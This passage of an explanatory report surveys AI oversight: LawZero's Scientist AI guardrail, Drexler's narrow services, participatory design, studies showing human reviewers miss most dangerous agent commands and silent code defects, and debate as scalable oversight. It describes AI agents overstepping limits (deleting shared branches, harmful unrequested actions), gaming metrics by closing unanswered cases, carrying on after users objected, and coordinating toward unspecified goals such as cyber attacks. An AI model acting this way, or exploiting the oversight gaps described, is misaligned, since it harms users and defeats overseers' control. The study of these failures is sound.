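*C3AI* (2025) tested how closely models trained this way follow particular principles, which it said nobody had done before. The models followed prohibitions better than positive instructions. This is a difficulty for the public constitution, which consists mostly of positive instructions.

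More specific rules are easier to check. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) collected about 15,000 criteria from OpenAI's thousand participants for judging answers to 986 prompts. In one prompt, a manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead asks how to avoid hiring them without getting sued. The participants' criteria include warning the manager about the legal penalties and not encouraging job adverts aimed only at men. Two people reading the same answer would probably agree on whether it met these criteria, but would be less likely to agree on whether it was "most respectful".

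In a follow-up test with new answers to 140 of the prompts, the scores correctly predicted which answer a given person preferred a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They matched the crowd's combined ranking in about three-quarters of comparisons. They also showed differences between OpenAI's models, so a developer could use them to notice that a new version has moved away from what people want, but they are too imprecise to prove that a single answer broke a rule. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the shorter version of the criteria, with about four per prompt, often reflects the participants' dominant views.

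All these criteria apply to what a chatbot writes in reply to a prompt. The agent that deletes a team's shared branches could still meet them, because the violation is in its actions and its written summary might be respectful. A public panel could write a rule against irreversible actions that nobody asked for, but someone would still have to read the agent's logs to see whether it obeyed.

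## Designing AI that needs less supervision

Designers can reduce the work of overseeing an AI system by limiting what it can do, or by building it without goals to pursue. For example, if an agent cannot delete code branches, nobody has to search its logs for deleted ones.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) divide agency into three parts, each a matter of degree. *Affordances* are the actions open to a system, *goal-directedness* is a preference for some outcomes over others, and *intelligence* is knowledge and the ability to reason with it. They claim that people can lose control of an AI system only if it has all three, so removing any one of them would deal with most of the risk. A chess program, for example, prefers winning to losing and plays better than any person, but its affordances are limited to moving pieces.

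Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI is designed to have no goals of its own. Eric Drexler's proposal gives each AI service a small, limited task. Contestable and participatory design has the people an AI affects help write its rules and challenge its mistakes, without changing the AI's abilities.

### An AI that estimates what is true

Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, founded the non-profit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to build Scientist AI. Companies train current models to imitate human writing, then reward them for answers people approve of. Bengio thinks either step can give a model goals nobody asked for, because human writing reflects human drives and a model can win approval by flattering or deceiving people.

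The core of Scientist AI is the Predictor, which takes a statement in ordinary language and returns the probability that it is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", with the output 0.05. A chatbot instead calculates the probability of each possible next word, which depends on what people tend to write as well as on what is true.

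Before training, software sorts the data into facts and claims. Measurements, the results of running code and proved theorems count as facts. Almost everything else becomes a record that someone said something, such as "a newspaper wrote on 3 May that the bridge is unsafe". That the bridge is unsafe is a separate hypothesis, and the Predictor estimates its probability from how well the hypothesis explains all the evidence. The Predictor therefore has to explain lies in the data and has no incentive to imitate them. It also treats "ignore all previous instructions" as a record of what somebody wrote, not as a command.

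The training also never rewards the Predictor for what happens after it answers, a property LawZero calls consequence invariance. A system rewarded for forecasts that later came true could gain by changing the world to fit them. LawZero compares this danger to a footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup, plays for Brazil, and throws the game. The Predictor learns only from a fixed dataset, so it has no such incentive, though it can still estimate the consequences of an answer when asked.

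That ability makes it useful as a guardrail, a check that can block another system's actions or its own answers. The designers first specify a harm. The Predictor then estimates the probability of that harm if the action goes ahead (p₁) and if it does not (p₀), and the guardrail calculates the rise in log-odds:

rise = ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − ln(p₀ / (1 − p₀))

The guardrail blocks an action if the rise in risk reaches a chosen threshold. An action that raises the risk from 2% to 10% scores about 1.7. Doubling a risk from 0.1% to 0.2% scores about 0.7, roughly the same as doubling it from 2% to 4%, so the rule can also block actions that increase a small risk of something terrible. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would, but also a 30% chance that revealing this would lead to harm, so the system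 returns "noprediction".

### How strong the safety argument is

A Predictor trained this way might still turn out dangerous by accident. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, argue that this is very unlikely, because a serious harm such as an escape from human oversight would require the Predictor to underestimate risk many times in a coordinated way. Their main theorem is short:

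probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

Randomly initialised Predictors are grouped by how far their answers are from the ideal ones. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group, and C is the most that training can multiply that share by. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the probability would be at most one in a million.

Those numbers are invented, and nobody can calculate the real ones directly. The theorem follows in a few lines of algebra once C has a limit, so the argument depends on whether C and R are small. To suggest that R is tiny, Bengio and colleagues imagine a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that would have to misjudge 10,000 messages to cause a mass harm. If one Predictor in a hundred made each error, and the errors were independent, the share making all of them would be 10<sup>−20,000</sup>. They rightly don't rely on this figure,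 because a network that misreads one message will often misread thousands of similar ones. They propose searching for dangerous Predictors among those with similar training error, which could refute the claim if it found many but could not prove it.

The theorem does not cover misuse, honest mistakes caused by missing data, agents built on top of the Predictor, or several Predictors interacting. The paper also states what sorting facts from claims must achieve, but gives no finished algorithm for doing it. This is a serious gap because the rest of the design depends on that step and most text consists of claims.

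### What LawZero has built so far

By late 2026, LawZero had published mostly theory. Its research page listed overviews of Scientist AI and an experiment showing that existing language models could often detect when researchers had disturbed their internal activity. LawZero is now receiving money to build Scientist AI. It began with $40 million from philanthropists, and in July 2026 LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from NVIDIA to train and test the core components. In September, Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million, according to LawZero (2026). Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a favourable essay from November, says LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with the guardrail.

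The 2025 proposal was to make an early guardrail by fine-tuning an existing model, and to train a Scientist AI from scratch later. Fine-tuning is quicker, but the model keeps what it learned by imitating people. If LawZero builds the 2027 guardrail by fine-tuning, the theorem will not apply to it, and buyers will have to judge it by its test results, as they would any other classifier.

### Many narrow services instead of one agent

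Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, questioned whether anyone needs a general agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argued that a growing collection of AI services could do the tasks people want done, such as driving cars, proving theorems and designing spacecraft. These services could also develop new ones, without any single system that pursues its own long-term aims. He called this comprehensive AI services.

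LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as a system that does a particular task with a fixed amount of resources in a fixed time. Such a system can still have broad knowledge. A superhuman translator, for example, would have to know a great deal of history and science, but its job would end once it had translated the text.

Developers can limit a service without understanding how it works inside, by deciding what information it receives, how large it is, what it remembers between jobs and whether it can change. They also keep the product separate from the process that improves it. Separate research services propose a new version, and people can test it before release, unlike in many superintelligence scenarios, where a self-improving agent rewrites itself out of sight.

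Drexler's later essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World* compares this to the way large organisations put people on the Moon. In what Drexler calls an open agency, several AI models propose plans, others look for flaws, people choose a plan, and specialised systems carry out its parts on fixed budgets. A system that has to finish a job on time and within budget has little reason to gather unlimited resources. But Drexler also wrote in 2019 that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and that the same services would make dangerous agents easier to build.

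### Letting affected people specify and challenge a system

Some errors are in a system's specification, where no reviewer can catch them. Sasha Costanza-Chock's *Design Justice* (2020) describes airport body scanners whose operator presses a button for "male" or "female". The machine then flags bodies that differ from its model of that sex, however attentive the operator is, so transgender travellers face extra searches.

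In participatory design, designers try to prevent such errors by involving the people affected before anyone builds the system. The practice grew out of Scandinavian workplaces in the 1970s, where trade unions and computer scientists worked together on the technology that employees would have to use. Advocates of design justice go further by asking who benefits, who is harmed, and whether the people whom designers usually overlook can lead the work. A system designed in these ways may still belong to a company or a public body, unlike Te Hiku Media's community-run models.

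In *WeBuildAI* (2019), Min Kyung Lee and colleagues tried this with a non-profit in Pittsburgh that sends surplus food to charities. Donors, volunteers, staff and recipients compared pairs of possible destinations, and the researchers built a model of each person's priorities. For every donation, each model ranked the charities and gave more points to those it ranked higher. The distribution became fairer, and the exercise exposed inconsistencies in how the staff had been deciding.

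Contestability applies once the system is running. *Contestable AI by Design* (Kars Alfrink and colleagues, 2022) lists its requirements, including explanations, a way to request human review, and tools that let outsiders examine the system. The person affected often knows something no reviewer can see, has a strong reason to speak up, and doesn't have to stay alert for hours.

However, a right to object can shift the work of checking onto the people least able to do it. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, a government system calculated welfare debts by averaging people's yearly income, and recipients had to disprove the results themselves. The scheme ran for years and produced hundreds of thousands of unlawful demands.

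### Allocating housing repairs

Suppose a council owns 10,000 homes and receives more repair requests than its crews can handle. A mother writes, in imperfect English, that water is dripping near the fuse box.

The council could give the whole job to a general agent and tell it to reduce the average waiting time. The agent would read messages, book crews, order parts, write to tenants and close cases. It might trace six complaints about damp to one broken roof and have a roofer's quote ready by morning. It might also lower the average by doing the easy jobs first, or by closing cases when tenants don't reply. The table compares the alternatives.

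| Design | Errors it makes impossible | Errors that remain | What the council loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor that only advises | Closing a case or cancelling a visit, since it can do neither | Underestimating danger in blocks where tenants rarely report faults | Automatic bookings and messages |
| Narrow services | A scheduler leaking medical details that it never receives | Mistakes in passing a case between services | Noticing the roof, unless someone builds a service for that |
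| Contestable and participatory design | None outright | Harm before a challenge succeeds, or to tenants who never complain | Speed, and rankings too complex to explain |

The staff choose what to ask the Predictor. They could ask how likely someone in flat 12 is to be injured if nobody comes today. If they asked only how likely each tenant was to sue, its predictions might be accurate, but the council would repair the homes of the tenants most likely to sue, even if other tenants were in more danger.

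The council could instead keep the general agent and use the Predictor as its guardrail. But the guardrail compares each action with doing nothing, and doing nothing leaves the water dripping. Bengio and colleagues say that their framework assumes that holding back is the cautious choice, and that other cases need separate analysis. The guardrail might also let the agent postpone the visit to flat 12 by a day, thirty times in a row, because each delay adds little risk. They acknowledge that the risks of individually acceptable steps can add up, and suggest a total risk budget but leave the details to future designs.

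Narrow services could fail flat 12 even if each one follows its rules. The service that reads messages files the case as "leak" and leaves out the fuse box. The urgency service treats leaks as routine, so the scheduler books a visit for next week. A general agent that read the whole message might send an electrician.

If electricians and tenants had helped to write the categories, they would probably have made water near electricity an emergency. If they missed this, the mother would still get a notice that read "leak, routine, nine days" and a number to call. The notice would help only if she could read it and someone answered the phone. The best choice here is probably narrow services that follow rules written with tenants, an easy way to challenge them, and a general agent that can suggest a new roof but cannot order one.

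### Users can turn a predictor into an agent

A user could turn the Predictor into an agent by writing a short program that asks it which action would best achieve a goal, carries out that action, reports the result and asks again. Bengio and colleagues described this loophole in their 2025 proposal. Developers made today's agents in a similar way, by further training models that predicted the next word and connecting them to tools.

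In reply, they propose having another copy of Scientist AI check each question and answer and refuse those that are too risky. They add that no technical measure is enough without laws and treaties. The check can work while LawZero or a trusted operator runs the system, but anyone who obtained a copy of the system could remove the check.

The safety case also keeps any goals in ordinary code outside the Predictor, where people can read and audit them, which is an advantage over an agent whose goals are hidden in billions of numbers. But the theorem covers only the Predictor, and LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says that agentic extensions are part of its current research. LawZero will therefore need a second safety argument for those extensions, which many customers are likely to want.

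### General agents may win commercially

Drexler expected weak demand for general agents because services could provide the same things. This part of his argument has held up less well in the market. Developers now leave coding agents to work through the night, and an open-ended instruction such as "earn me money" is valuable to whoever gives it, even if separate services could do all the useful work.

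The 2019 report also gave the impression that each task would get its own model, trained from scratch, but the technology developed differently. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the report neglected foundation models, large models that developers train once and then adapt to many tasks.

Drexler replies that systems with several components have become dominant, and that most "agentic" products organise limited tasks. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 441*, credits him with foreseeing, before ChatGPT, that people would first encounter powerful AI as a collection of services. Both sides are partly right, because companies often build narrow products from general models. But a repair scheduler built on a general model may also be able to write a phishing email. Its narrowness depends on its permissions, which an administrator can quickly change.

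LawZero's guardrail faces a different commercial problem. It will help only if AI companies and their customers install it, as BGR's *LawZero Will Be An 'Honest' AI That Protects You From Rogue Agents* points out. Because they could keep their agents, the guardrail is easier to sell than a replacement. Companies do adopt safeguards that also save their users time. Anthropic, for example, made its own automated check the default in 2026. A guardrail that often stopped useful work would be much harder to sell without a legal requirement.

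### Narrow systems can combine in unplanned ways

A collection of limited services might together behave like an agent that nobody designed. Drexler himself raised this possibility in 2019 and called for more research. Events in 2026 made the worry more concrete. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* describes incidents in which AI agents coordinated towards goals that nobody had specified, such as launching cyber attacks. Those agents had much more freedom than a repair scheduler, so the incidents show that AI systems can coordinate in this way but provide little evidence of how often narrow services would.

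Drexler proposes countering collusion by giving the components opposing roles. Collusion requires a shared improper goal, and he expects critics, competitors and monitors with different training and limited communication to disrupt it. This approach is sensible but works less well if every component is a copy of the same foundation model and has the same blind spots.

It also would not help with a case like flat 12, where no services colluded. To find that kind of fault, the council would have to send test cases, including badly written ones, through the whole chain and compare the resulting visit dates with those an experienced electrician would choose.

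## Whether people notice when an AI system goes wrong

People who oversee AI at work usually get no hint that there are mistakes to find, and most of what they see is correct. Yet *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 agent systems in use, 74% of which rely mainly on human evaluation. Researchers test how well people do this job by giving them AI output with known faults and counting how many they catch.

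### Biased advice about job applicants

European law relies on human overseers to stop AI from discriminating. In 2023, European Commission researchers tested whether overseers do this by running an experiment with 1,411 people who work in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe the experiment in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

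Members of the public first played the applicants, adding up numbers against the clock and deciding how much of a small loan to repay. The researchers then trained AI models to predict who would do well. The "fair" models ignored gender and nationality. The "generic" models used them, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. Each professional made twelve choices, each between two applicants, either alone or with one model's advice, and earned more if the chosen applicant had performed well. The researchers warned those who had a generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

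The professionals followed the discriminatory advice as often as the fair advice, but they didn't follow either closely. Even when the model graded one applicant well above the other, they picked that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Most of them would have earned more by always following the model's recommendation. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore report algorithm aversion, a tendency to disregard a machine's advice, rather than automation bias.

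Even this weak influence changed who got the job or the loan. Professionals who decided alone somewhat favoured women. That preference disappeared with the fair model and became a preference for men with the generic one.

The Commission has described the result in two ways. EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision making* (2024) said that overseers "largely ignored AI advice", while its *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) stressed that overseers were just as likely to follow the advice whether or not it was fair. Both statements are true, but a reader of only the later one could easily conclude that the professionals had generally followed the AI's advice.

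An American experiment found much closer agreement with the AI. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) describes how 528 people recruited online had four minutes to read five CVs and pick three candidates for interview. Two qualified candidates were white, and two equally qualified ones were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. The fifth was plainly unsuitable, so the researchers could discard answers from people who weren't reading. Participants did this once without AI and three times with simulated AI recommendations. The table gives the researchers' estimates for well-paid jobs.

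| AI recommendation | Chance that a participant picked mostly white candidates |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| Balanced | 49% |
| Moderately favours white candidates | 75% |
| Recommends only white candidates | 90% |
| Moderately favours the other group | 25% |
| Recommends only the other group | 9% |

When the AI was moderately biased, at a level Wilson and colleagues based on measurements of real language models, participants' choices did not differ significantly from the AI's. Even people who rated the recommendations as poor could move a long way towards them. Taking a test of unconscious associations beforehand made participants about 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit racial stereotypes, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

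Most of these participants had little or no experience of hiring, and nobody's career depended on their choices. The researchers also had to discard more than 400 answers because of a mistake in the simulated recommendations. A more basic problem is that the candidates were equally good, so any single choice was defensible. This kind of bias becomes visible only across many decisions, and each participant saw just one extreme case. A recruiter who screens one vacancy at a time has the same problem, but a colleague who compares a year's shortlists by race could spot the bias quickly.

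It isn't clear why the American participants followed the AI so much more closely. Their candidates were equally qualified, so they may have used the recommendation to break the tie. The European professionals had visible differences to weigh, money at stake and a summary of their own preferences. No experiment has varied these conditions one at a time. In both studies, the bias remained even though a person made the final choice.

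### One dangerous command among many

A biased shortlist can look reasonable. A command that would wipe a database should be easier to recognise, and Anthropic tested whether people stop one. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in which an AI agent asked permission for its commands. They knew that someone was evaluating them but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor swapped the text of one request for a clearly dangerous command. (Nothing harmful ran if the tester approved it.)

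Only 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6%) refused the dangerous command, while Anthropic's automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers stopped about 17% of the commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. That decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but fatigue can't explain all the approvals, because about five in six testers approved the command even early on.

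Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, while people blocked six that the classifier had let through. Using both checks would therefore have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone, and raised the detection rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. A human check on top of the classifier adds almost nothing, at least for reviewers working in these conditions.

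The testers were not working on their own projects. Developers whose own team would lose work might read more carefully, though they are also more eager to finish. Anthropic does not report how often the testers or the classifier refused harmless commands in this test, and a reviewer who refused every command would have scored 100%.

Data from real users offers some clues about how carefully they read, but cannot settle the question. Claude Code users, for example, reject 39% of plans and 3% of single commands. Plans are well suited to review because they arrive before the work starts, they are in ordinary language, and the developer usually has an opinion about them. Still, 39% is not a detection rate, because many users probably reject plans that are safe but not what they want.

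Anthropic also examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among those in which users approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in which the classifier checked actions. An AI model graded the sessions, and because users chose their own settings, the two groups may have been doing different work. Still, the results don't suggest that people are much more vigilant on their own projects.

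### Five dangerous actions in a thousand

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, five of them dangerous, and a person reviews them all. At a detection rate of 13.6%, the reviewer catches 5 × 0.136 = 0.68 of the dangerous actions on average and misses 4.32. If detections are independent, the chance of missing all five is 0.864<sup>5</sup>, or about 48%. The table repeats the calculation for other detection rates.

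| Detection rate | Average number caught | Chance of missing all five | Chance of catching all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (testers after 50 or more requests) | 0.25 | 77% | Below 0.01% |
| 13.6% (all testers) | 0.68 | 48% | Below 0.01% |
| 89% (classifier) | 4.45 | Below 0.01% | 56% |
| 99% | 4.95 | Below 0.01% | 95% |

The 48% figure may be too optimistic. Each of Anthropic's testers saw only one dangerous command, so testers may differ widely in ways the average doesn't show. If about one tester in seven reads everything and the rest read nothing, a company with a single reviewer has an 86% chance of missing all five dangerous commands, though the average number caught would still be 0.68.

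The company could not learn much from a refusal either. If the reviewer turned down 3% of all requests, as Claude Code users do, there would be 30 refusals, and on average fewer than one would concern a dangerous action. The classifier does far better, but it still has a 44% chance of letting at least one of the five dangerous actions through. That risk may be acceptable for files with a backup, but not for actions that nobody can undo.

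### Checking hard and missing the fault

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) found that people often do check a coding agent's work, but look at the wrong things. In the study, 36 people completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and had an obvious fault in two others, which made the automatic checks fail. In the remaining two, it had a defect that the checks did not reveal. Participants were told that passing these checks did not guarantee correct code.

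Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 cases (39%), although they did at least one further check in 65 of the 71. These checks were often generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to review its own work. In 35 cases, participants produced evidence that exposed the defect, but in five of these they did not realise what it meant.

An overall detection rate depends heavily on which faults the researchers choose to plant. In one task, the agent's code for adding up members' bills ignored refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund immediately reveals this fault, because the total should be zero. Nine of twelve participants fixed it. Only one of twelve fixed the fault in another task, where the code wrongly merged back-to-back classes in the same room because it used "less than or equal to" instead of "less than".

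In 34 of the 43 failures, participants still rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at four or five out of five, so a manager would learn almost nothing by asking reviewers whether they are sure. Time was a better sign. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not, though some of the extra time presumably went on the repair.

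Knowledge of programming mattered more than familiarity with AI. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, whereas experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. (There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.)

A visible failure seemed to make people more alert, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after an obvious one. When one correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. That last group had only six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive.

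The effects of feedback may last longer. After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Their checks were better targeted, though no more frequent. Practice could explain some of the improvement, since everyone received feedback before the second round.

These were small exercises with planted bugs, but experienced developers describe similar habits. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 of them for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, including 12 from the large technology company where the researchers work. Some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the agent's code was correct. They generally aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight, which is sensible unless the tests miss something important.

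*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes a faulty login check produced by Lovable, a service that builds apps from written descriptions. The check's logic was reversed, so it blocked legitimate users and admitted everyone it should have kept out. Nothing in the process of building and publishing the apps caught the error. More than 170 apps went out with it, and one of them exposed 18,697 user records. Testing the login as an unauthorized user would have revealed the fault.

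### Better displays and false confidence

A clearer display might direct reviewers to the right place when they are looking in the wrong one. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tried this in three studies of an agent that carries out tasks on the web. The participants in each study were 12 employees of a large technology company.

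The study began with the agent's ordinary record of its steps, which participants found long and repetitive. In one task, people used the agent to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of twelve attempts ended with a wrong answer.

The researchers then compared shorter summaries. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants noticed 39% of the time with a flowchart of its steps and 65% of the time with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks were not balanced between the displays, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but participants' explanations suggest that it is real. They often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's approach was reasonable. A sensible list of steps can reassure people even when the agent made a mistake in one of them, such as misreading a price.

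For the last study, the researchers built a new display around the list of requirements and linked each item to the evidence for it. Participants who correctly rejected a wrong answer took 230 seconds on average, down from 271 with the ordinary record. Accuracy rose only from 72.9% to 77.1%, or two more correct judgements out of 48. Participants who accepted a wrong answer were also more confident with the new display, rating their confidence at 4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6 with the ordinary record.

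The study had too few participants to rule out a useful gain in accuracy, or a loss. The rise in false confidence is a warning to companies that plan to fix oversight with a better interface. A green tick next to a requirement reflects the agent's own assessment, which may be wrong.

### Where people and AI catch more together

The best evidence of success comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, and AI software can mark possible growths on the screen as they appear. *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy* reports a Danish trial of 795 patients. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 59.1% of patients examined with the software and 46.6% of those examined without it.

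If the doctors had accepted every mark, they would also have removed more harmless tissue, but the trial found no significant increase. They seem to have been able to tell the software's false alarms from real growths. Conditions were unusually good for this, because the software pointed to a particular spot and a trained person could look at it immediately and decide within seconds. The trial provides less evidence about growths that the software failed to mark, which are the closest equivalent to a silent defect.

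People and AI can also do well together because they notice different things. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), a human worked with a team of AI agents on three X-ray experiments. The human detected 12%, 12% and 26% of the specialist agents' errors. These rates look as bad as those of Anthropic's testers, but the agents were catching errors too. The agents often diagnosed problems from code and logs, while the human checked whether the results made physical sense. Removing the human because of the low percentages might remove the only check on physical plausibility.

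Noticing an error is also not enough if the system doesn't respond. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* classifies failures of AI agents and finds that in 38 of 152 cases, nobody noticed the error before it affected later actions or other people. But in 25 of 42 failures with less autonomous agents, the user noticed and objected, and the agent carried on or escalated.

### Whether reviewers lose their skill

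Detection rates measure how well people review AI now, but not whether they will still be able to after years of relying on it. Colonoscopy also provides the most direct evidence on Bainbridge's worry that skill fades without use. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In colonoscopies performed without AI, the share in which doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% in the three months before the centres introduced the software to 22.4% in the three months after.

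The researchers studied 1,443 existing records and did not assign anyone at random, so the mix of patients may have changed, for instance if doctors used the software more for some kinds of patient than for others. The review found no other direct evidence that doctors lose skill in this way.

A later Norwegian trial, by contrast, found little lasting change in how well doctors performed without the software. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with the software. Experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients before the period and 27.2% after it, a difference that chance could easily explain. For inexperienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% while they had the software and was 36.3% afterwards.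 Hardly any of the gain between the before and after periods remained once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. In the Polish study, the odds of finding an adenoma fell by an estimated 31%, with a plausible range of 11% to 47%. For the experienced doctors in the Norwegian study, the range was from a 24% fall to a 12% rise. A fall of 11% to 24% would fit both ranges. The studies also counted different growths, and the Norwegian measure left out the smallest, which are presumably the easiest to overlook.

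For programmers, the evidence is more about learning skills than losing them. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) reports an Anthropic experiment in which learners who had AI write their code scored 17% lower on comprehension. Those who used it to ask about concepts scored above 65%, which suggests that how people use AI matters more than whether they use it. The paper also cites a ten-week study of 32 students in which those who relied more on AI learned less, though this may be because weaker students relied on it more.

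In the survey behind *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), working developers said that with AI they step through code less often and lose track more often of what the code is supposed to do. Yet they reported practically no change in how they find and fix bugs. Self-reports are weak evidence on this point, given how confident people were in code with silent defects.

Any effect on beginners would take years to show. *Vibe Coding* (2026) warns that companies that stop hiring junior developers will have no senior ones in five to ten years. That is a forecast, but it matters here because advanced programmers fixed more than three times the share of silent defects that beginners did.

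### Conditions for good review, and the trial that is missing

People review AI well when they can compare its output with something they know independently, such as what a growth looks like or what a bill should come to. It helps if a cue points them to a specific place that takes only seconds to check. They also need expertise in the task, few enough items to spend time on each, and feedback on what they missed. Reviewing a plan meets several of these conditions, while approving single commands in a long session meets almost none. Reviewers looking for bias in hiring should examine a whole year's decisions.

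Good cues also reduce the amount of checking people have to do. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of the first system's output but 29.6% of the second's, probably because the second gave better signals about which answers needed checking.

None of this proves that redesigned oversight would work for AI agents, because the favourable results come from different tasks and mostly from small groups. To settle the question, researchers could randomly assign developers to four arrangements for several months, on their own projects:

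- ordinary permission requests;
- a redesigned process, in which a colleague with no stake in the deadline reviews about ten important actions a day and regularly learns what they missed;
- an automated classifier alone;
- the classifier together with the redesigned process.

The researchers would plant harmless imitations of dangerous actions and count how many each group stopped. They would also have to record how often each group refused safe actions, how much time it spent, and how well the developers could find faults without AI at the end of the study.

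Such a trial is feasible. If each reviewer met one planted action, about 100 people per group would usually be enough to distinguish a detection rate of 13.6% from one of 30%. Distinguishing 89% from 95% would take about 320 per group, or 1,280 in all, not many more than Anthropic's 1,053. The most informative comparison would be between the classifier alone and the classifier with redesigned human review. Anthropic's testers caught six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier missed. If rested, well-informed reviewers did no better, companies would have good reason to have people review plans and results instead of commands.

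## Whether checks keep up as AI becomes more capable

In Anthropic's test, an AI classifier caught far more dangerous commands than people did. If companies respond by having AI check AI, safety will depend on how well a check works when the system being checked is more capable than the checker. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for both this problem and the methods meant to solve it. One method is debate, in which two AI systems argue before a weaker judge. Another is nested oversight, in which a trusted system checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next.

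According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of the largest AI developers using such methods in production. Evidence on these methods therefore comes from experiments, while evidence on the checks companies do use comes largely from incidents they disclosed in 2026.

### Debate before a weaker judge

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a method called debate, in which two equally capable AI systems defend opposite answers to a question and a person or a weaker model decides which is right. The judge may be unable to work out the answer alone, but confirming a mistake that someone has pointed out is often easier than finding it. If true answers are easier to defend than false ones, training models to win debates should also make them more honest.

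*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reading a debate between AIs helps people judge more accurately. Human judges made 507 decisions about technologies that few people know well, such as supersonic airliners. Each judge chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. It did not improve when a single AI adviser argued for one of the statements instead.

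Debate raised people's accuracy from below the 50% expected from guessing to somewhat above it. Accuracy started low partly because the researchers deliberately arranged for about half the judges to begin with a false belief about the topic. Groups did better than individuals, and with weighted voting their accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

AI judges benefited less reliably from reading debates. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to about 79%, though that drop could be due to chance. Adding more AI judges did not significantly help. When copies of the same model deliberated, a judge who alone had the right answer gave it up more often than a judge who alone had the wrong answer corrected it.

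*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for such mixed results. The study paired stronger models with weaker judges on programming and logic problems. One copy of the stronger model proposed an answer, a second copy (the critic) agreed or disagreed, and the judge decided whether the answer was correct. The critic helped in three of five pairings, mostly by stopping the judge from accepting wrong answers. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections without checking them.

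The three pairings that benefited were the most capable of the five, though five is too few to establish a rule. A single critique produced nearly all of the gain, so a developer could skip longer debates.

The best format may depend on how weak the judge is. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AI advisers tried to resolve their disagreement step by step. The weakest judge did 6.3% better on average with this method than with debate, but stronger judges did slightly worse. A developer would have to repeat such tests whenever the judge or the supervised model changed.

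### When training pushes against the judge

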